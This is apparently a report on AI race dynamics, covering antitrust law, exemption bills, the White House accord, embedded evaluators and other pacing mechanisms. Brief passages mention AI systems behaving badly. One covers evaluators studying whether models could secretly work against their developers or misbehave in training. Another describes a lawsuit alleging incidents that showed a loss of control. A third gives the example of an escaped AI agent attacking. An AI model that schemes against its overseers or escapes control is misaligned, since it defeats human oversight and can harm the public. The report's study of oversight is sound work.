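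OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival that is close to AGI could also raise antitrust problems. Felstead argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as a company's own decision rather than an agreement. But OpenAI also promised to assist the rival and to settle the details case by case, which would presumably require the rival's consent. Carrying out the promise could therefore create an agreement to restrict output.

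### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

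The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

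The case was two days old when Stan described it, and no court had tested these claims. The plaintiffs will probably have difficulty first in showing an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest competitors agreed, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Public statements can be such facts, but supporting a slowdown in general is different from promising to hold back a particular model.

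Both sides can cite the companies' later conduct. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic could suggest an agreement, but each company gave its own security reasons, and rivals kept releasing new models. If there was an agreement, it did not stop the companies from competing. An agreement can be illegal even if it fails, but consumers must show a loss to collect damages.

The lawsuit could also make cooperation harder whatever its outcome. If plaintiffs can use a request for legal permission as evidence of guilt, lawyers may advise executives to stop asking for it. Executives may also say less about their plans, making it harder for rivals to judge whether they are likely to be careful.

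### The case for a narrow exemption

Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies but thinks legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation. He proposes that Congress amend the NCRPA to allow output restrictions tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. Alternatively, Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats.

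U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks followed the second model in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill they introduced on 23 July, five days before the employees' letter. The bill covers six groups of risks, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, loss of control over an AI system and AI that dangerously improves itself.

The bill would protect two kinds of conduct:

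- Companies could share information or assistance to deal with one of these risks.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce one of them. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat Chinese Espionage* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presented the bill mainly as a defence against foreign adversaries. The second kind of conduct goes well beyond that, because it could include much of the slowdown Amodei proposed among American companies.

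To claim the protection, the companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger.

The purpose test could be hard to meet, because companies often have several reasons for slowing down. OpenAI was short of computing power when it considered a slowdown in September, and Anthropic's winter delay was also meant to protect valuable property from theft. If either had been part of an agreement, a plaintiff could have argued that commercial motives played a substantial part.

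The bill is looser in other ways. The companies would have to notify the department but would not need its approval, and the bill sets no time limit on a delay. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might not learn that their suppliers had agreed to slow down.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case for the bill. It was written by people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. They argue that new guidance from the agencies would not bind private plaintiffs or protect companies under state law. They also cite Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. He testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

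One of their examples is early government access to unreleased models. A recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a new model before release. If one developer offered 90 days instead, it might fall 60 days behind its rivals. In the first section's example of two evenly matched developers, a delay of about two months would lower one developer's chance of winning from 50 percent to 25 percent. If both agreed to offer 90 days, each would keep its 50 percent chance, but the agreement might look like an output restriction.

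Congress does not appear to have passed an antitrust exemption by mid-November. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, before negotiations over it.

### The case that existing law is enough

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He also says AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thinks existing law can accommodate cooperation on safety. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that existing laws already apply to dangerous or untested products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects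 these statements. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks there is more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, according to the summary of Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

The companies' conduct supports this view to some extent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reportedly worked together against copying in April, and by September they had been discussing safety for weeks. If antitrust law had been the main obstacle, one might expect them to have asked the Justice Department what it would allow. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer but said on 17 September that none had asked. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that would rather not share information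 with its rivals could use antitrust law as an excuse.

Kanter's argument is weaker when applied to pacing. A developer can make its own product safer without anyone's help, but it will still face pressure from rivals that do not make theirs safer. Gan's calculation suggests that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Khan's reliance on existing law has a similar weakness, because liability alone did not stop early releases in Choi and colleagues' model.

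The officials' assurances are also clearest for the least risky kinds of cooperation. Woodward's example was the 2014 statement on cyber threats. According to Mondaq, that statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

### The charge that an exemption would shelter a cartel

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies were trying to keep challengers out. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

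The request also appears to have become broader, or at least to have looked broader to outsiders. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

President Trump's objection was almost the opposite of Ferguson's. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same proposal could weaken some companies and protect others, but the two objections cannot both be right about its effect on the leaders as a group.

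An exemption alone would be a poor way to keep challengers out, because it would let companies slow down together without forcing an entrant to join them. The entrant could use the time to catch up. Ferguson's concern is stronger, as he said, when regulation accompanies the exemption. Costly tests could hold back entrants while the exemption let the leaders stop competing with each other. By November Amodei was also calling for federal rules, so the combination is a real possibility.

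Profit does not show whether a slowdown is a cartel, because in Choi and colleagues' model an agreement to wait and test can make two firms richer and their products safer. The agreement's terms are better evidence. A limit is more credible as a safety measure if it begins when an outside evaluator finds a danger and ends when the developers have fixed it than if the companies can start and extend it as they like. Companies that are worried only about safety should also have no need to discuss prices or customers.

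Critics can point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a case where security and commercial advantage already overlap. The project gives its members exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model so that they can find weaknesses in important computer systems. A restricted release can keep a dangerous ability away from attackers and also give the chosen companies an advantage over those left out. aicentral cites an analysis suggesting that the arrangement could breach section 1.

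### Guidance instead of an exemption

The agencies could clarify the law without Congress, but they have had no general guidance on how competitors may collaborate since December 2024, when they withdrew their guidelines from 2000. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies took public comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Woodward said in September that the administration was also considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI.

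In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber does not name the experts or give exact numbers, so its account is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

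The experts disagreed about whether safety should count at all in antitrust analysis. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents courts from accepting less competition in return for more safety. If the second expert is right, a private plaintiff could still win a lawsuit over a slowdown even if the agencies promised not to sue.

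Guidance would help most with joint tests and threat sharing, because these are probably lawful already but make company lawyers nervous. Companies can ask the US Justice Department for a business review, which states whether the department would challenge a proposed agreement. A review can take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. Companies planning to limit how fast they develop AI would have more time for a review, and they would have to describe the limit's terms to someone outside the industry.

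An American antitrust exemption would not protect developers that operate in Europe from a case under EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable.

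A law that required every frontier developer to stop at certain danger thresholds would largely avoid the antitrust problem in the United States because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance to an exemption, because the developers had shown that their incentives would not keep the public safe. Such a law would also apply to companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, but in June Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such legislation.

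## Governance mechanisms and the pressures they address

A law that binds every developer relieves pressure from rivals more directly than a promise does. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, hurrying earned a developer one extra point whatever its rival did. If a regulator catches a developer that hurries with probability d and fines it F, being careful becomes the better choice when dF is greater than 1. A regulator that catches one offender in five would therefore need a fine worth more than 5 points. Developers would no longer have to trust each other, but they would have to believe that the regulator will act.

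### Legal minimums

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or restrict sales of its model in Europe. In the United States, California's SB 53 already applies, New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

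SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a developer in a close race. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of three percent of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue, which could outweigh the gain from skipping a test.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

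SB 53 also lets each developer write the framework it must follow, a weakness that larger fines would not fix. A company can comply by following a framework with few binding safeguards, as Anthropic reportedly did. None of these laws limits how fast a developer may advance.

Companies can also weaken a common rule before it takes effect. A May 2026 draft of an executive order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to new models, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that President Trump delayed signing after the industry and David Sacks objected. The order he signed in June allows up to 30 days.

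A weak federal law could lower the minimum requirements by overriding stronger state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi criticizes a leaked draft bill by Anthropic for this. He thinks the bill is stronger than a rival proposal in some ways but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would override so much state law.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits each company to four layers of control:

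- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and prevents them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

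The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies agreed to meet to develop standards. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* leaves open whether the four steps will later become law.

Government officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, which the news outlet CNA reported from a White House statement.

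| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for its controls, and held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies agreed only to "aim" for the board meeting. The auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards, so it may at first have to judge a company's controls without an agreed benchmark.

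The accord could reduce accidents if the audits are thorough, but it does little about the pressure to hurry because, as Gan found, it leaves the gain from speeding up unchanged. It also does little for trust between rivals, because auditors report to the company's own board and the accord does not require them to publish their findings. Developers that did not sign, including the Chinese ones, have none of these duties.

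### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have appointed embedded evaluators, but Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have done so as of early December. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, making hidden capabilities visible helps firms sustain a safe pace. The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to.

| Company and evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
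| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic: Accenture | Early stage, with less access than METR | Fewer rights than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings after redactions |
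| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The details about Anthropic come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those about OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

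METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how competition can limit this mechanism. The report gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment.

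An earlier pilot involved less redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot examined the danger from agents used inside the companies, while the November report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Information about that speedup is much more useful to a rival, so the difference in redaction does not show that Anthropic became more secretive in general.

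OpenAI's programme gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired think it is retreating from Altman's promise.

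Both companies also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder for one evaluator to compare developers, and a pacing agreement would need those comparisons.

Anthropic chose Accenture even though the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other major business with the developers they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

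Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. But banks cannot choose their supervisors or end the arrangement if they dislike the results.

Even full access may not be enough if evaluators have too little time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

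### Pledges that depend on everyone signing

A developer can pledge to slow down on the condition that all its rivals make the same pledge. In the first section's payoff table, signing this pledge carries no risk. If the rival refuses, the pledge never takes effect, and both developers hurry and earn 2 each, as they would have without it. If the rival signs and both keep their word, they earn 3 each. In the prisoner's dilemma version, someone must also punish cheating, because each developer gains a point by breaking the pledge.

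A single refusal can block a pledge that needs every developer to sign. If each of six developers is independently 90 percent likely to sign, all six will sign only 53 percent of the time. A pledge that needed any five signatures would take effect 89 percent of the time, but it would let one developer refuse to sign and still benefit from the restraint of the other five, which requiring all six signatures prevents.

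Treaties have the same trade-off. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and it has still not taken effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a lower threshold and took effect in 2005, but without the United States.

Anthropic's June statement about slowing down if others did came close to such a pledge, but none has yet taken effect among the leading developers. A formal pledge would also raise the antitrust problem described in the previous section. If it required every frontier developer to sign, it could lapse whenever another company reached the frontier. Giving new entrants a fixed period to join would reduce that risk.

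### Sharing the prize

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *windfall clause* in 2020. A developer that adopts one promises to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. This reduces the incentive to race by making winning less profitable.

In the first section's example, the prize was worth 100, and skipping tests brought a developer a benefit of 13 against 10 in harm. If the winner gives away a share t of the prize, the benefit of skipping falls to 13(1 − t). Once t reaches about 23 percent, the benefit no longer exceeds the harm, and the developer has no reason to skip the tests.

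Two evenly matched developers each still expect 50 from the race if they split the shared part of the money between themselves, but only 38.5 if they give it to the public. Developers should therefore find it easier to agree to share with each other than with the public, but antitrust authorities would have more reason to object to rivals pooling their profits.

There is little evidence about how such clauses work in practice. Anthropic recently contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, but giving away 5 percent of the prize in the example would only cut the benefit of skipping tests from 13 to about 12.4. Competition can also undermine promises to share the prize, as it can promises to be careful. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns but announced in May 2025 that it would drop the caps. Altman explained that they had made sense when one dominant AGI project seemed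 likely, but not when there were many strong AGI companies.

A windfall clause also covers only profits, so a company that wants to be first for influence or prestige would still have a reason to hurry.

### A matchmaker that charges a fee

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an independent body that AI developers could choose to join. A Pigouvian tax is one set equal to the harm that an activity does to others. The matchmaker would find developers that could gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries, arrange the terms, and charge them for the service. It would spend the fees on research into making AI behave as intended.

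The proposal builds on a model in which two developers each decide when to launch. Launching costs I and has a probability π of being safe, a disaster causes a loss of D, and the follower gets a share S of the value. The race leads one developer to launch when the value of its project, V, reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). Launching is worth the risk only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

With I = 1, S = 20 percent, π = 80 percent and D = 5, a developer launches when the value reaches about 2.1, even though launching is not worthwhile until it reaches 3.1. Between those values, the developer expects to lose by launching, but it would lose more by letting its rival go first. Kapelko calls this interval the "Suicide Region". If safety research raises π to about 93 percent, both values become 1.8 and the interval disappears.

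The mechanism would therefore make the launch safer without slowing the race. In the example, the developer launches at a lower value than before. The public could still find a 7 percent chance of disaster unacceptable.

Cooperation makes both developers' projects more valuable, which brings the launch closer and leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra expected harm and assumes that large developers would still gain plenty from the deal. Combining Kapelko's formulas for the fee and the gain shows when this is true. For two developers that are each worth V, the gain covers the fee only if

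D < μV / (λe<sup>−λτ</sup>)

where μ is the yearly growth of V, λ is the rate at which research improves safety, τ is the time spent on research before launch, and λe<sup>−λτ</sup> is the improvement in safety from one more year of research. If V grows by 20 percent a year and another year of research makes a launch 16 percentage points safer, D must be less than about 1.24 times V. For two developers worth $1.5 trillion each, they would join only if a disaster would cost less than about $1.9 trillion. A global catastrophe could cost far more. The matchmaker could charge less to attract members, but the fee would then no longer cover the harm that the deals cause.

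Kapelko also assumes that developers rarely cooperate directly because it takes too much effort to work out which of their assets fit together, agree on terms and check that both sides keep them. But Anthropic already rents computing power worth tens of billions of dollars from its rivals SpaceX and Google. Developers share discoveries less often, possibly because they want to keep them secret, and a matchmaker would not change that.

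Developers could also avoid the fee by dealing directly once they have met. Kapelko proposes excluding those that do, since losing future deals would cost them more than the fee. This threat weakens as developers learn to work together, and six developers form only 15 pairs.

The research funded by the fees could also speed up the race, because work on making AI more reliable often makes it more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the research has this effect, no number of deals can make the mechanism work, and so proposes funding only projects whose results have little connection with general capability, although this is hard to measure. Nobody has tested the mechanism, so the case for it rests on the model and on comparisons with institutions such as patent pools.

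### Government purchasing rules

A government could counter pressure from customers who want fewer safeguards by buying only models that meet safety requirements. The US government already sets conditions on the AI it buys, but for other purposes. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders*. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause pushed suppliers to remove limits on how their models could be used.

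Government purchases may also be too small to change a developer's behaviour. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 percent of a developer's revenue and government contracts provide 1 percent, roughly the upper limit of what Anthropic reports. The developer would lose money by adding the safeguard just to keep those contracts. If banks and hospitals that provide another 10 percent of revenue also required it, the safeguard would pay for itself once the profit margin on sales to all these customers exceeded about 18 percent.

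Purchasing rules would have to cover harm to outsiders explicitly, because buyers already have reason to demand protection for themselves. A new administration could reverse these rules. Under the September ruling in Washington, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because of a safeguard built into its model.

### Conditions on chips and computing capacity

Governments could allow chipmakers and cloud companies to supply large amounts of computing power only to developers that pass independent safety checks. The requirement would also cover new entrants, which need chips as much as established developers do. The US licensing rule for computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is not a safety rule, but it shows that a government can regulate developers through their suppliers. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests a similar approach using the electricity and water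 that data centres need, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Letting suppliers judge safety themselves would be risky, because several of them compete with their customers. Google or SpaceX could use a safety condition as an excuse to cut off Anthropic. An independent body should therefore decide which developers meet the conditions. Even then, the conditions would do little about an open-weight model after its release, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

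Supply contracts could also make it cheaper to slow down. A contract might let a developer postpone payments for unused capacity during a pause if an outside evaluator confirmed that the pause was needed for safety. In the earlier example of a two-month pause, this would apply to $250 million of idle capacity. But the developer would still bear the cost of delaying its next model, which would probably be larger, and suppliers would charge extra for the right to postpone.

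### Thresholds for entrants

Rules can apply automatically to any developer that reaches the frontier, including new entrants that have not signed anything. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

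Computing thresholds are easy to apply but become outdated. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2025 would take a quarter as many in 2027. Distillation can help an entrant reach a dangerous level of ability with less computing power. The EU partly avoids this problem because the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. California's revenue threshold protects small companies, but it could exempt one with a dangerous model.

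Governments could reduce the number of developers through mergers or create a cautious public developer, but the one-shot models suggest that either could backfire in some conditions.

### Agreement between countries

National thresholds cannot bind an entrant that trains and releases its model elsewhere. Amodei has proposed four levels of international agreement, from easiest to hardest:

- banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
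- testing models for dangers before release, possibly through a global standards body
- limiting the speed at which AI systems can improve themselves
- slowing or pausing AI development as a whole

The United States and China do not yet have a binding agreement at even the first level. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The two sides planned another exchange by November, but they do not appear to have agreed on any limits on AI by early December.

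An incident channel could still prevent misunderstandings, such as one country mistaking an attack by the other's escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. The channel gives up little competitive advantage, which may explain why it came first. The third and fourth levels would require each country to check what happens inside the other's laboratories. Anthropic's redactions suggest how hard that would be, since the company hid evidence from American rivals even when it had chosen the evaluator.

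### Rules that entrench the leaders

Safety rules can protect incumbents, as critics of pacing argue, but how much they do so depends on who pays for the rules and who writes them. In the earlier example, tests costing each developer $50 million a year took about 7.5 percent of an average Chinese start-up's revenue. If the three start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic paid for a shared testing body in proportion to their revenue, each would pay about 0.25 percent of its revenue, which is about $1.6 million for the average start-up and about $120 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

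Duties that increase with a model's danger would spare newcomers with harmless models and protect the public better than an exemption for small companies. A developer with a weak model might only have to report the model's size and test results, while one with a model that could help build weapons would face the full checks however little it earned. Regulators would also have to apply the same tests to models already on the market. Otherwise, incumbents could keep selling models that an entrant would not be allowed to release.

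Deciding who writes the standards is harder. Under the White House accord, the six signatories meet to develop them, so a few large companies could write the rules for everyone, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere had warned. Giving smaller developers, customers and outside researchers votes on a public standards body would reduce this risk. An expiry date on each rule would also reduce it, because lawmakers would have to review whether the rule still improved safety.

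### Mechanisms and pressures compared

| Mechanism | Pressure it relieves | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimums | Rivals | In force in the EU and California; New York follows in January | Low fines in California, and developers write their own frameworks |
| White House accord | Rivals, slightly | First deadline on 31 December | No penalties or duty to publish audits |
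| Embedded evaluators | Rivals | Working at Anthropic and OpenAI | Companies control access and redact evidence |
| Pledges that need every rival | Rivals | None in effect | One refusal can block them |
| Windfall clause | Rivals | Few related examples | Cannot share influence or prestige |
| Fee-charging matchmaker | Rivals | Theory only | Unaffordable when the danger is great |
| Purchasing rules | Customers | In use for purposes other than safety | Small purchases and changing governments |
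| Safety conditions on computing power | Rivals and entrants | Export licences, but no safety conditions | Suppliers may compete with their customers |
| Contracts that allow pauses | Suppliers | Proposal only | Do not cover the cost of falling behind |
| Frontier thresholds | Entrants | In EU and California law | Can miss cheaply trained models |
| International agreement | Foreign rivals and entrants | US–China dialogue without agreed limits | Hard to verify |
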